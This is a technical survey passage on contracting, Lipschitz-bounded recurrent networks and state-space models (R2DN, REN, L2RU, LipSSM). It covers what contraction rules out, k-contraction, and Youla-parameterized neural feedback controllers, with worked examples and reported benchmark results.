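The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) of Barbara, Wang and Manchester keeps the linear equations of a REN but sets D₁₁ = 0. It also replaces the individual activations with a whole network φ that has Lipschitz bound 1:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + bₓ,

v(t) = C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + bᵥ, w(t) = φ(v(t)),

y(t) = C₂x(t) + D₂₁w(t) + D₂₂u(t) + b_y.

Since v(t) no longer depends on w(t), there is no equation to solve. The network φ can use sandwich layers or Lipschitz-bounded convolutions. It can also be a Lipschitz-bounded transformer, whose attention layers cannot be written as an equilibrium network.

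The contraction proof is a small-gain argument, which shows that a loop is stable because the total amplification around it is below 1. Take two copies of the model with the same input. The bound on φ gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δv‖. Now suppose that some P ≻ 0 satisfies

V₊ − V < ‖Δw‖² − ‖Δv‖², where V = ΔxᵀPΔx,

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero. This condition involves only the linear part, and it implies that the gain from w to v is below 1. When φ closes the loop, the right-hand side is at most zero, so V falls at every step. Because the inequality is strict and quadratic, V falls by at least a fixed factor.

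Letting the inputs differ and adding γ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ to the right-hand side also imposes a Lipschitz bound γ. Summing over time then gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖ when the initial states are equal.

### Computing the linear part

The implicit form used for RENs, with F = EA and B̃₁ = EB₁, turns the contraction condition into

[E + Eᵀ − P̃, Fᵀ; F, P̃] ≻ [C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, B̃₁B̃₁ᵀ].

The free parameters are C₁, B̃₁, a matrix X with 2n rows and columns, and an n × n matrix Y. Set

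H = XᵀX + εI + [C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, B̃₁B̃₁ᵀ],

and read off P̃ = H₂₂ and F = H₂₁. Then E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ), A = E⁻¹F and B₁ = E⁻¹B̃₁. The size of X depends on the number of states but not on the number of neurons.

In a one-state example, let C₁ = 1, B̃₁ = 0.5 and XᵀX + εI = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.75]. Then H = [2, 0.5; 0.5, 1], E = 1.5 and A = B₁ = 1/3. The linear part has a gain of (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5 from w to v. For any 1-Lipschitz function φ, the slope of the state map lies between 0 and 2/3.

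With a prescribed γ, H gets extra terms for the other input and output weights, much as in a REN. Barbara and colleagues also introduce a restriction, setting D₂₂ = 0 and keeping the norms of D₁₂ and D₂₁ below √γ, because they found no simple way to parameterize all admissible direct paths while keeping D₁₁ = 0. The input can still reach the output within one time step through φ, but they expect the restriction to reduce flexibility somewhat when γ is tight.

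The number of parameters in X still grows with n². Barbara and colleagues suggest replacing XᵀX with a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one, or using many small linear systems in parallel. They have not yet tested either option in detail.

### How much of the multipliers training absorbs

Unlike the REN condition, the small-gain test contains no multipliers. The usual way to make it less conservative is to rescale the signals in the loop with two invertible matrices, replacing v with Mv and w with Nw. The refined test requires the rescaled linear part to have a gain below 1 and the rescaled network, Nφ(M⁻¹v), to be 1-Lipschitz. Barbara and colleagues argue that an R2DN doesn't need M and N, because the rescaled parts are another linear system and another network that describe the same model. Training adjusts both parts, so it can find the rescaled version directly.

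The argument is correct if the chosen family of networks contains Nφ(M⁻¹v). The family of sandwich networks contains it whenever the 2019 matrix inequality certifies its Lipschitz bound, but a family that limits the norm of each layer separately may not.

Joint training can even get around limits that rescaling cannot. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 1.2ReLU(x(t)),

whose slope is 0.5 or −0.7, so it contracts. With φ = ReLU, the linear part has a gain of 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, and with a single signal no rescaling changes the product of the two gains. But the same model is −0.1x(t) − 0.6|x(t)|. Choosing φ(v) = |v|, which sandwich layers represent exactly, lowers the gain of the linear part to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

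Conversely, an R2DN whose φ is a sandwich network is a REN with a layered D₁₁. Adding the matrix inequality for φ to the one for the linear part gives the REN contraction condition, apart from boundary cases. R2DNs with these layers therefore represent no functions that certified RENs cannot, and they share the limits of a fixed P, so their advantage is computational.

### Timings and errors

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs on system identification, observer design, feedback control and image classification, with each image fed in as a sequence of pixels. The R2DNs trained much faster and reached similar losses and accuracies on most tasks. The difference in training time was least obvious for the observer, which trains on one-step predictions instead of long simulations. For the acyclic RENs, the team used an efficient gradient computation that works backwards through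 the neurons one at a time. The table gives the trained models' evaluation times.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 identification, per time step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| Reaction-diffusion observer, per time step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control, per time step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| MNIST, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| CIFAR-10, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

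The R2DN was slightly worse than the REN on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10, and better as an observer. The models had similar numbers of parameters within each task, but that does not make them equally expressive, so Barbara and colleagues also fitted one-state models of increasing size to a fixed nonlinear function. Greater accuracy required more computing time in both classes, but the time rose much faster for RENs.

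These comparisons cover only models without a prescribed γ, so they don't show how much the restriction D₂₂ = 0 hurts performance. The speed-ups are for GPUs, and computing neurons one by one is less of a disadvantage on a CPU.

### Deep state-space models

An R2DN still has to process a sequence one step at a time, because φ affects the next state. Deep state-space models remove this feedback. Each layer is a linear dynamical system followed by a static nonlinear function, and the output sequence of one layer is the input sequence of the next.

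A linear recursion allows a shortcut called a parallel scan. Two steps of x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) combine into

x(t+2) = a²x(t) + au(t) + u(t+1),

which is again a linear step. A GPU can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The number of successive rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 2,048 steps need only about 11 rounds of pairing, plus a similar number to fill in the intermediate states. If a is a matrix, each combination involves a matrix product, so the method works best when the matrix is diagonal.

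L2RU, which Massai and colleagues developed at EPFL in Lausanne, is a deep state-space model with a prescribed gain. For r layers, it computes

y₀ = K_in·u, yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + μᵢ(gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)), y = K_out·y_r.

Each gᵢ is a linear system that starts from a zero state and has gain at most γᵢ. Each μᵢ is a static function with Lipschitz bound ζᵢ and μᵢ(0) = 0, for example a sandwich network. The triangle inequality gives

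‖yᵢ‖ ≤ (1 + γᵢζᵢ)‖yᵢ₋₁‖,

so the gain of the whole model is at most ‖K_in‖·‖K_out‖ times the product of the factors 1 + γᵢζᵢ. Scaling K_out makes this product equal to any prescribed γ. Training can adjust every γᵢ and ζᵢ, and the scaling compensates.

Multiplying layer bounds can greatly overestimate the gain here, because it doesn't account for layers that subtract from their input. If each of three layers computes y − y/2, the stack has a gain of 1/8. The product of the bounds is 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is 27 times too large.

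### When the bound is also incremental

Massai and colleagues state their guarantee as a gain, but under their assumptions it is also an incremental gain. A linear system responds to the difference of two inputs as it would to any other input, and μᵢ has a Lipschitz bound, so the proof still holds with Δyᵢ in place of yᵢ. Each layer's linear part is stable, so the influence of the initial states also dies out through the stack, and the model is contracting.

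If μᵢ satisfied only ‖μᵢ(z)‖ ≤ ζᵢ‖z‖, as z·sin(z²) does with ζᵢ = 1, the result would be a gain bound but not an incremental bound. Biases that make μᵢ(0) nonzero break the gain bound, since a zero input then produces a nonzero output, but the incremental bound still holds. With a nonzero initial state, the incremental bound holds if both copies start from the same state, while the gain bound needs an extra term. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) include such a term in their definition of gain in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*.

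The distinction affects the L2RU model tested on Cascaded Tanks. That model used gated linear units, which multiply one function of the input by a sigmoid of another. The slope of a standard gated linear unit grows without limit as the first factor grows, so the proof gives at most a gain. The model's learned initial state adds the extra term.

### A complete parameterization for square systems

To build a linear system with gain below γ, Massai and colleagues use a standard criterion, the bounded real lemma. For a system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with output Cx(t) + Du(t), it requires a P ≻ 0 with

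[P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB; −BᵀPA, γ²I − BᵀPB] ≻ [C, D]ᵀ[C, D].

Choose C and D freely, add any positive definite matrix to the right-hand side, and call the sum G. The construction scales the parameters so that G₂₂, the lower right block, stays below γ²I. What remains is to make the left-hand side equal to G:

P − AᵀPA = G₁₁, −AᵀPB = G₁₂, γ²I − BᵀPB = G₂₂.

Let S = γ²I − G₂₂. If B is square and invertible, the last two equations give AᵀPA = G₁₂S⁻¹G₁₂ᵀ. The first equation then gives P = G₁₁ + G₁₂S⁻¹G₁₂ᵀ. This P determines A up to an orthogonal matrix Q, which we construct with a Cayley transform. Finally, B = −P⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹G₁₂.

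For example, if γ = 2, C = 1.5, D = 0 and G = [3, −1; −1, 3], then S = 1, P = 4, A = 0.5 and B = 0.5. The resulting system has a gain of 1.5·0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is below 2 as required.

Each linear system must have equal numbers of states, inputs and outputs, but K_in and K_out adapt the model to data of any dimension. Massai and colleagues describe the parameterization as complete for square systems, apart from a negligible set. But as printed, it can represent only systems where A has a positive determinant, because their Cayley transform always gives det Q = 1. With one state, for example, it cannot represent A = −0.5. Letting Q also have determinant −1 would fix this, as would adding an extra state with a negative eigenvalue.

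### The diagonal version

The matrix A in this construction is dense, which rules out an efficient parallel scan. A later version makes A diagonal, with complex entries

λⱼ = exp(−exp(aⱼ) + i·exp(θⱼ)),

where aⱼ and θⱼ are free real numbers. The magnitude of λⱼ is always below 1. The construction fixes P = A*A + εI, where A* is the conjugate transpose, scales D to have norm below γ, and shrinks B and C by a common factor until the bounded real condition holds. The linear systems no longer have to be square.

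This version is direct but not complete, because a diagonal P cannot account for cancellation between states. Suppose two states follow x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.89x₂(t) + u(t), and the output is x₁ − x₂. The gain is 10 − 9.09, or about 0.91. Any diagonal P that certifies a bound for this system certifies the same bound for the system with −0.89 in place of 0.89 and output x₁ + x₂, whose gain is at least 10.5. The diagonal version therefore cannot produce the first system in this form unless γ exceeds 10.5. The particular choice of diagonal P matters less, since rescaling the states turns any positive diagonal P into the prescribed one without changing A.

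The experiments are consistent with this limitation. Massai and colleagues trained both kinds of linear system, without nonlinear layers, to imitate an eight-state system with gain 3, using prescribed bounds γ from 1 to 12. The dense version had a much lower error at every bound, and it matched the target's gain once γ was moderately above 3. At γ = 3 its gain was slightly below 3, probably because the formulas become ill-conditioned near the boundary. The diagonal version's gain remained well below 3 even with a loose bound.

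Starting values also mattered, particularly for systems with a long memory, which need eigenvalues with magnitude close to 1. The dense version can start with all its eigenvalues at one chosen magnitude, while the diagonal version can set each one separately. Random starting values hurt the dense version far more than the diagonal one.

On Cascaded Tanks, where each model had about 1,370 parameters, the dense version was more accurate but took 83.2 seconds to train, compared with 12.9 seconds for the diagonal version. The diagonal version's speed advantage grew with sequence length but shrank as the number of states increased. Zakwan and colleagues use the diagonal version in feedback controllers, where a scan helps only if the plant model can also run in parallel.

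### Passing matrices between state-space layers

LipKernel avoided multiplying layer bounds by passing a matrix X from each convolutional layer to the next. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, extend this method to linear systems with unlimited memory. Each layer computes v = Cx + Du and outputs σ(v). With W = Λ(2Λ − X)⁻¹Λ, a Schur complement turns LipKernel's layer inequality into

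x₊ᵀPx₊ + vᵀWv ≤ xᵀPx + uᵀX₋u.

In rescaled variables, this means that the matrix taking (P^(1/2)x, X₋^(1/2)u) to (P^(1/2)x₊, W^(1/2)v) has norm at most 1. A Cayley transform produces such a matrix, and undoing the scaling gives A, B, C and D. The whole network then has a prescribed incremental gain for zero initial states. P only changes the coordinates of the state, so its parameters add no new input-output functions.

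The formulas keep X ⪯ Λ in the intermediate layers, although the inequality allows X to come close to 2Λ, so they exclude some networks that satisfy the inequality. For the two-neuron network that computes |x|, this restriction raises the best provable Lipschitz bound from 1 to √2. Multiplying one of the Cayley-transform matrices by a number just below √2 would remove almost all of the restriction.

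Yoshino and colleagues searched for the largest slope of networks with one to eight layers and a Lipschitz bound of 1, and found values between 0.996 and 1.000. Because they varied the weights as well as the inputs, their search shows that some of these networks reach the bound, but a trained network may not.

They also trained two-layer models on x(t) = αx(t−1) + u(t) with output tanh(x(t)), using a bound of 10. For α = 0.9, a LipSSM with 50 parameters had a normalized squared error of 0.003, against 0.43 for the best LipKernel. For α = 0.1, the errors were 0.0005 and 0.13. That LipKernel has two layers with seven taps each, so its output depends on the last 13 inputs. Earlier inputs have almost no influence at this α, so limited memory cannot explain the error. Training difficulties seem a more likely cause, which weakens the comparison. The LipSSM took about 100 minutes to train, ten times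 as long as LipKernel, and its evaluation was roughly 8 to 14 times slower.

### Removing states without new matrix inequalities

Shrinking a model after training also reduces computation. The projection in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* needs no large semidefinite program, because it uses the matrix P that the direct parameterization has already computed. It also works for R2DNs, because a projection that never increases the distance between states, as measured by P, preserves their small-gain condition.

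The search for a good subspace works on the linear part. Each iteration matches the reduced system's frequency response to the original's at selected complex frequencies, in selected input directions, then moves those frequencies to the mirror images of the reduced system's eigenvalues across the unit circle. If the search converges, the result satisfies one of the three standard necessary conditions for minimizing the average error in the linear part.

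In the test on a random 100-state REN, the error of the linear part fell steadily as the reduced model kept more states, from 1 up to 50, but the error of the whole REN did not always fall with it. The observed sensitivity stayed below the prescribed bound of 2 at every size.

How much time this saves depends on the architecture. Reducing that REN from 100 states to 10 cuts the entries in A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ from 40,000 to 12,100. However, 10,000 of the remaining entries are in D₁₁, and an acyclic REN would still compute its 100 neurons one by one. In an R2DN, where D₁₁ is zero, the same reduction removes most of the weights outside φ.

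## Behaviours that contraction rules out

RENs, R2DNs and the deep state-space models built on stable linear systems all forget their initial state at an exponential rate. This is useful when the initial state depends only on when a recording began, but it is a defect when that state holds information the model should keep.

### One equilibrium and one response

When the input is held at a constant value u, a contracting network has at most one equilibrium, meaning a state x with f(x, u) = x. By the definition of contraction, states that start at a and b are at most Kαᵗ‖a − b‖ apart after t steps. Two different equilibria would stay the same distance apart forever, which is impossible once Kαᵗ < 1.

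An equilibrium also exists. Choose N large enough that Kαᴺ < 1. Applying F N times then shrinks every distance by a fixed factor, so this N-step map has exactly one fixed point x*. The state F(x*) is also a fixed point of the N-step map, because it makes no difference whether the extra step comes first or last. Hence F(x*) = x*. Setting b = x* in the definition gives

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ Kαᵗ‖x(0) − x*‖,

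so every trajectory converges to x*. Under constant input, a contracting model can't have two stable states, an oscillation that sustains itself, or chaos.

If the input repeats every T steps, the same argument applies to the map that advances the state by one period. This map has one fixed point. The trajectory that starts there has period T, and all other trajectories converge to it. Wu, Kanevskiy and Margaliot (2020), in *k-Contraction*, call the continuous-time version entrainment. A contracting model can distort a periodic signal, but it can't settle into a response with twice the period. A toggle switch pressed once per period has such a response, because it takes two presses to return to its starting state.

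The equilibrium also varies smoothly with the input. Suppose K = 1 and an input change of size d moves the next state by at most ℓd. The distance D between the two equilibria then satisfies D ≤ αD + ℓd, so D ≤ ℓd/(1 − α). In continuous time, with contraction rate c, Bullo and colleagues show that if the input changes no faster than r, the state eventually stays within about ℓr/c² of the moving equilibrium. A contracting model therefore cannot reproduce hysteresis that persists however slowly the input changes, as in a magnet whose magnetization depends on whether the field has been rising or falling. In a contracting model, the gap between the rising and falling curves vanishes as the sweep slows down.

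A pure integrator, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), keeps any initial difference forever, so it is not contracting either. A contracting model therefore can't count events indefinitely or track a position from velocity alone. An engineer can often put the integrator outside the learned part, for example by training a REN to predict velocity and then summing its output. These exclusions apply only to the model by itself, since a feedback loop between a contracting controller and a plant can still oscillate.

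### A latch and the length of memory

A latch stores one bit. A simple version is

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)).

With zero input, the map has stable equilibria near 0.96 and −0.96. A single input of −3 moves the state from 0.96 to about −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. Small errors in the stored value shrink because the slope of the map is only about 0.17 at either equilibrium. At x = 0, between the equilibria, the slope is 2, so nearby states separate. This separation keeps the two stored values distinct, and it cannot occur in a contracting system.

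A finite incremental gain is enough to rule out the latch. An input with a single pulse of −3 differs from an input that is always zero by a signal of size 3, but the resulting states differ by about 1.9 forever, which is a signal of infinite size.

The closest contracting substitute is a state that decays slowly, such as x(t+1) = αx(t) + bu(t) with α = 0.99. Under the same input, the difference between two trajectories halves in about 69 steps and is about 0.004% of its initial size after 1,000. Raising α to 0.999 extends the half-life to 693 steps. Multiplying the output by 1,000 keeps a difference detectable for another 687 steps at α = 0.99, but amplifies noise by the same factor.

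A prescribed Lipschitz bound makes this harder. With y = x, the gain of the leaky model is b/(1 − α), so a bound of γ = 1 with α = 0.99 requires b ≤ 0.01. A unit pulse then initially changes the output by at most 0.01. Under a fixed bound, moving α closer to 1 makes the effect of a pulse last longer but lowers the limit on its initial size.

### Limits that come from the matrix test

The limits above follow from the definition of contraction, so they apply to every contracting architecture. The matrix inequalities also exclude some systems that do contract, such as the earlier example x(t+1) = −2ReLU(x(t)), which no one-state REN with a fixed P can reproduce.

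A distance that depends on the state can prove that this system is contracting. Each unit of length counts as 4 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side. Two positive states a and b are then 4|a − b| apart, while their successors are negative and 2|a − b| apart. Negative states all go to zero. The new distance therefore at least halves at every step. Since it lies between one and four times the ordinary distance, the system is contracting with K = 4 and α = 0.5.

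A second state removes the difficulty without changing the metric. Let

s₁(t+1) = 0, s₂(t+1) = −2ReLU(s₁(t)), y = s₁ + s₂,

and start from (a, 0). The output is a, then −2ReLU(a), then zero, exactly as before. This model satisfies the REN condition with P = diag(5, 1) and Λ = 4. The fixed P had excluded one way of writing the system, but not its output. By the approximation theorem for RENs, extra states and neurons can do much the same for other contracting systems with a finite Lipschitz bound. No number of extra states gives a permanent latch.

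The multipliers cause a different loss, because the test has to cover every activation in a slope class at once. Take x(t+1) = σ(Wx(t)) with W = a[1, 1; −1, −1] and a > 0. If the class allowed slopes from −1 to 1, the two activations could be v and −v, giving a linear system with eigenvalue 2a, so a would have to be below 1/2. Gokhale and colleagues' condition for slopes between 0 and 1 holds for every a below 1. This limit is exact for ReLU, where the sum z of the two states follows z(t+1) = a|z(t)|. With tanh, the two activation outputs sum to zero, so the state reaches zero after two steps for any a. The test still rejects a ≥ 1 because it does not use the symmetry of tanh.

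### Evidence from recurrent networks

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) was an early study of what contraction rules out. It defines stability as contraction with K = 1, and proves that a model that uses only a finite window of recent inputs can approximate any such network. If α = 0.99, and each input has size at most 1 and moves the state by at most its own size, a window of 917 steps reproduces the state to within 0.01. With suitably decreasing step sizes, gradient descent also finds nearly the same weights for the windowed model as for the full one.

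They then trained RNNs and LSTMs with and without a stability constraint. Lower scores are better in every row except slot filling, the task of labelling the words in a travel query.

| Task and measure | RNN, free | RNN, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
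| Characters, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely reduced the RNNs' performance, but it removed most or all of the LSTM's advantage on characters and about a third of it on words. Miller and Hardt regard the language gap as illusory. On inputs from the data, the unconstrained character model shrank distances between hidden states after about 80 repeated steps, and the word model after about 100. This fits contraction with K above 1, which their constraint rules out. The gap may therefore come more from a restrictive sufficient condition than from contraction itself. They also tuned the training settings for the unconstrained models and reused them for the stable ones. However, they searched for the worst pair of hidden states by gradient ascent, which can miss worse pairs, and a model that contracts on typical text need not contract on other inputs.

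For physical processes, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, offer a closer comparison. A Chaos-Free Network (CFN) computes

h(t+1) = f·tanh(h(t)) + i·c,

where c depends only on the input, and the gates f and i are sigmoids of the input and the state. De Carli and colleagues proved that every CFN is input-to-state stable, meaning that the size of the state is bounded by a decaying term plus terms for the size of the inputs and biases. This does not bring two trajectories together. Suppose a constant input keeps f near 0 and c at 0.96, and i = sigmoid(20h − 10). The state then stays near 0 if it starts there and near 0.96 if it starts there, so the CFN acts as a latch for as long as the input is held.

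The Decoupled-Gate Network (DGN) removes the state from both gates. For inputs in a fixed range, f then stays below some number less than 1, so each layer contracts whatever its weights. On a simulated pH reactor, the CFN had a fit of 96.1% and the DGN 95.6%, where 100% is perfect. On a four-tank system, the averages were 94.0% and 92.6%, and leaving out the first 25 steps reduced the gap from 1.5 points to 0.7. The stronger property lowered the fit only slightly in these tests, but both plants are flow processes that settle under constant inputs, so the results don't show how the DGN would perform on a plant with a real latch.

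### Memory that fades slowly

In some signals, the influence of a value j steps back can fall as a power, j⁻ᵖ, rather than exponentially. With p = 1.5, this influence is about the same as 0.99ʲ after 1,000 steps, but roughly 6,000 times larger than 0.99ʲ after 2,000.

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, works out what this costs in forecasting. If each step shrinks state differences by at least a factor α, the average influence of an input j steps back is at most a constant times αʲ⁻¹. For a target with p > 1, the mean squared forecasting error is then at least

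C[δ/log(e/δ)]²ᵖ⁻¹, where δ = −log α,

provided that α is close to 1 and the sensitivities of the state to the input and of the output to the state stay within fixed limits. For p = 1.5, lowering this floor a hundredfold requires δ to fall about tenfold, for example by moving α from 0.99 to 0.999. The number of states is a smaller obstacle. For linear models free to choose their decay rates, Song proves that the number needed grows as the square of log(1/error), so going from an error of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ requires about four times as many.

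In the experiments, the error depended on whether the target outlasted the model's memory, rather than on the power law itself. With α fixed, a diagonal state-space model left 1.1% of the variance unexplained for a power-law target. It left 0.0007% for an exponential target that decayed at rate α, and 4.5% for one that decayed more slowly, however wide the model. As α approached 1, the diagonal model kept improving, but a gated network stopped improving with some error remaining, so being close to the stability boundary is necessary but not sufficient for fitting these targets. The targets were synthetic, with a context of only 64 steps, and an unexplained variance of 1.1% would be acceptable in many applications.

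Training must also be able to reach the stability boundary. *StableSSM* (2023) traces the difficulty of learning long memories to recurrent weights approaching this boundary. Reparameterizing the weights made slowly fading memories easier to approximate without changing the set of models, which is encouraging for direct parameterizations. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) reports that the eigenvalues of trained models cluster near 1 when a task needs long memory and near 0 when it needs selective forgetting.

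### When the restriction costs little

A model only has to match its plant on the states and inputs where it will be used. A contracting model can't reproduce the upright equilibrium of a damped pendulum, and it will mispredict a swing that goes over the top. But it can be accurate close to the hanging position, where the pendulum contracts in a suitable metric.

An observer can contract even if its plant does not, as the latch shows. If a sensor measures the latch's state as y, the observer x̂(t+1) = tanh(2y(t) + u(t)) is correct, and each new estimate does not depend on the previous one.

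The restriction may also help, since Revay and colleagues cite evidence from system identification and reinforcement learning that stability and Lipschitz bounds improve generalization. The results on the thermal process support this, but those on the F-16 data do not. Stability seems a good assumption when the plant itself is stable.

### Weaker requirements

The smallest change is to let α exceed 1 in the REN condition. The equilibrium equation keeps its unique solution, and differences between trajectories grow by at most a factor α per step, up to the constant K. With α = 1.001, that is a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 steps. The relaxed condition admits integrators and slow oscillators, and its growth limit is useful for simulations of known length, but it no longer guarantees convergence or a finite gain over unlimited time. It helps little with the latch, whose slope of 2 requires α ≥ 2,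 because the bound then permits thousandfold growth in ten steps.

Orbital stability allows sustained oscillation, so it suits rhythmic systems such as a walking robot. It requires trajectories to approach a closed orbit but not to agree on their position along it. For example, in polar coordinates, trajectories of the system ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = 1 approach the unit circle from every starting point except the origin. Two trajectories on the circle stay the same angle apart, so timing errors never decay, and repeated disturbances can make the phase drift without limit. The property also can't hold from every starting point, since the origin is an equilibrium.

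k-contraction replaces lengths with volumes. A system is k-contracting if the volume of every small k-dimensional parallelepiped shrinks exponentially as it moves with the flow, so k = 1 is ordinary contraction and k = 2 concerns areas. For a linear system ẋ = Ax, the requirement is that any k eigenvalues of A have a sum with negative real part. Wu and colleagues give the example A = diag(3, −4), where areas shrink at rate 1 although one direction grows at rate 3.

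A continuous-time latch can satisfy this condition. In

ẋ = −x + tanh(2x), ẏ = −3y,

the slope of the first equation is at most 1 and that of the second is −3, so areas shrink at a rate of at least 2. The equilibria at x ≈ ±0.96 both remain stable. Wu and colleagues point to epidemic models as a practical case, because they typically have one equilibrium without the disease and another with it.

Periodic orbits are still impossible for k = 2 when the system has no time-varying input. The flow would map such an orbit onto itself while shrinking the area of any surface stretched across it toward zero, but a fixed closed curve can't bound surfaces of arbitrarily small area. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) states the stronger result that every bounded solution converges to the set of equilibria. This result doesn't cover most solutions of the diagonal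 example, which grow forever. *A sufficient condition for k-contraction of the series connection of two systems* (2021) notes that 2-contracting systems with periodic forcing need not entrain, meaning converge to a solution with the same period as the forcing. Nor does 2-contraction give a Lipschitz bound, because a tiny change in a pulse can change which equilibrium the latch reaches.

k-contraction rules out fewer behaviours as k grows. The Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three states, is 3-contracting because it shrinks all volumes at a constant rate. 3-contraction alone therefore does not rule out chaos. *Generalized Lyapunov conditions for k-contraction* (2023) gives a stricter condition for k = 3, based on constant matrices, that excludes chaos and leaves only fixed points and limit cycles as attractors.

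Direct tests of k-contraction also become large because they use a matrix with one row for every choice of k states. For 50 states, the matrix has 1,225 rows when k = 2 and 19,600 when k = 3. The conclusions about periodic orbits don't carry over to discrete-time models like RENs. For example, the map (x, y) → (tanh(−2x), 0.1y) shrinks every area at least fivefold per step, yet x can alternate forever between about 0.96 and −0.96.

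## Learning stabilizing controllers with a Youla parameter (2021 to 2026)

A feedback controller reads measurements from a plant and sends back a control input. Using a stable network as the controller does not guarantee a stable loop. Take the plant

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

and the controller u = 0.2x. The plant contracts on its own, and the controller is a static function with Lipschitz constant 0.2. Together they give x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), which grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

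The small-gain argument used for R2DNs shows that any controller with a Lipschitz constant below 0.1 leaves the loop contracting, because the plant's gain from u to x is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This limit excludes u = −0.9x, even though that controller brings the state to zero in one step. If the plant is unstable, its gain is infinite, so no controller satisfies the small-gain condition.

The Youla parameterization avoids this limit by changing the signal the network receives. According to Kučera's *Youla-Kučera Parameterization*, Youla, Bongiorno and Jabr discovered it in the 1970s, and Kučera discovered it independently. The original version describes every linear controller that stabilizes a given linear plant. The recent work replaces the parameterization's free linear part with a contracting neural network.

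### Feeding the network innovations

Let the plant be linear, with a disturbance d₁ on the state and sensor noise d₂:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + d₁(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + d₂(t).

The engineer first chooses matrices K and L that make A − BK and A − LC stable. These define a base controller, which estimates the state with an observer and feeds back the estimate:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + Lỹ(t), u(t) = −Kx̂(t), where ỹ(t) = y(t) − Cx̂(t).

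The signal ỹ is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and its predicted value. Wang and colleagues add the output of a contracting, Lipschitz system Q, the Youla parameter, which receives only the innovation:

u(t) = −Kx̂(t) + ũ(t), where ũ = Q(ỹ).

To see why this is safe, subtract the observer equation from the plant equation. The estimation error x̃ = x − x̂ follows

x̃(t+1) = (A − LC)x̃(t) + d₁(t) − Ld₂(t), and ỹ(t) = Cx̃(t) + d₂(t).

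The control has disappeared, because it enters the plant and the observer in the same way. The innovation therefore depends on the disturbances and the initial estimation error, but not on anything Q does. The plant state follows

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + BKx̃(t) + Bũ(t) + d₁(t).

Signals pass from the disturbances to the innovation, then through Q to the plant, and never return to Q. Each of the three parts contracts and has a finite Lipschitz bound, so the whole chain does too, however large the gain of Q.

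For example, take the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d₁(t) with y = x and K = L = 0.7, and let Q multiply the innovation by 100. A single disturbance of size 1 drives the state to about 101 before it decays to zero. If the factor of 100 multiplied the measurement instead, the state would grow about a hundredfold at every step. The Youla form thus guarantees stability but not good performance, which has to come from training.

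### Every suitable controller has this form

Wang and colleagues also prove the converse for linear plants: any controller, linear or not, that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz can be written in the Youla form with a contracting, Lipschitz Q.

The proof constructs Q by connecting the given controller to a copy of the observer. The controller receives Cx̂ + ỹ in place of y, and the combined system has ỹ as its input and u + Kx̂ as its output. The observer then has the same equation as the plant, with Lỹ as the disturbance and ỹ as the sensor noise. Since the original loop is contracting and Lipschitz for all disturbances, Q is also contracting and Lipschitz. Adding Q's output to −Kx̂ gives the original control u.

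The plant in the opening example is stable, so K and L can both be zero. The harmful controller u = 0.2x corresponds to a Q with the state equation x̂(t+1) = 1.1x̂(t) + 0.2ỹ(t), which is unstable and therefore not allowed. The good controller u = −0.9x corresponds to x̂(t+1) = −0.9ỹ(t), which is stable.

When Q is a REN, the controller is called a Youla-REN. The approximation theorem for RENs implies that Youla-RENs can approximate any controller covered by the converse, as long as the innovations stay within a fixed limit.

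### What a nonlinear Q adds

The 2021 work that introduced RENs included a control example with a linear plant. Step disturbances of up to 10 act on the plant, and the control must stay between −5 and 5. The disturbance and the control enter the plant in the same way, so holding the output at zero against a constant disturbance requires an equal and opposite control.

A linear Q responds in proportion to the disturbance. If its response must stay within 5 for a disturbance of 10, it can cancel at most half of any steady disturbance, even a small one. A nonlinear Q can fully cancel disturbances of up to 5 and cancel a smaller fraction of larger ones. In the test, only the nonlinear Q quickly drove the output to zero after small disturbances.

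As with the random stable models described earlier, only the REN's output weights were trained. The closed-loop output is linear in these weights, which made training a convex problem. Stability holds for every disturbance, but the optimization enforced the control limit only on sampled disturbances.

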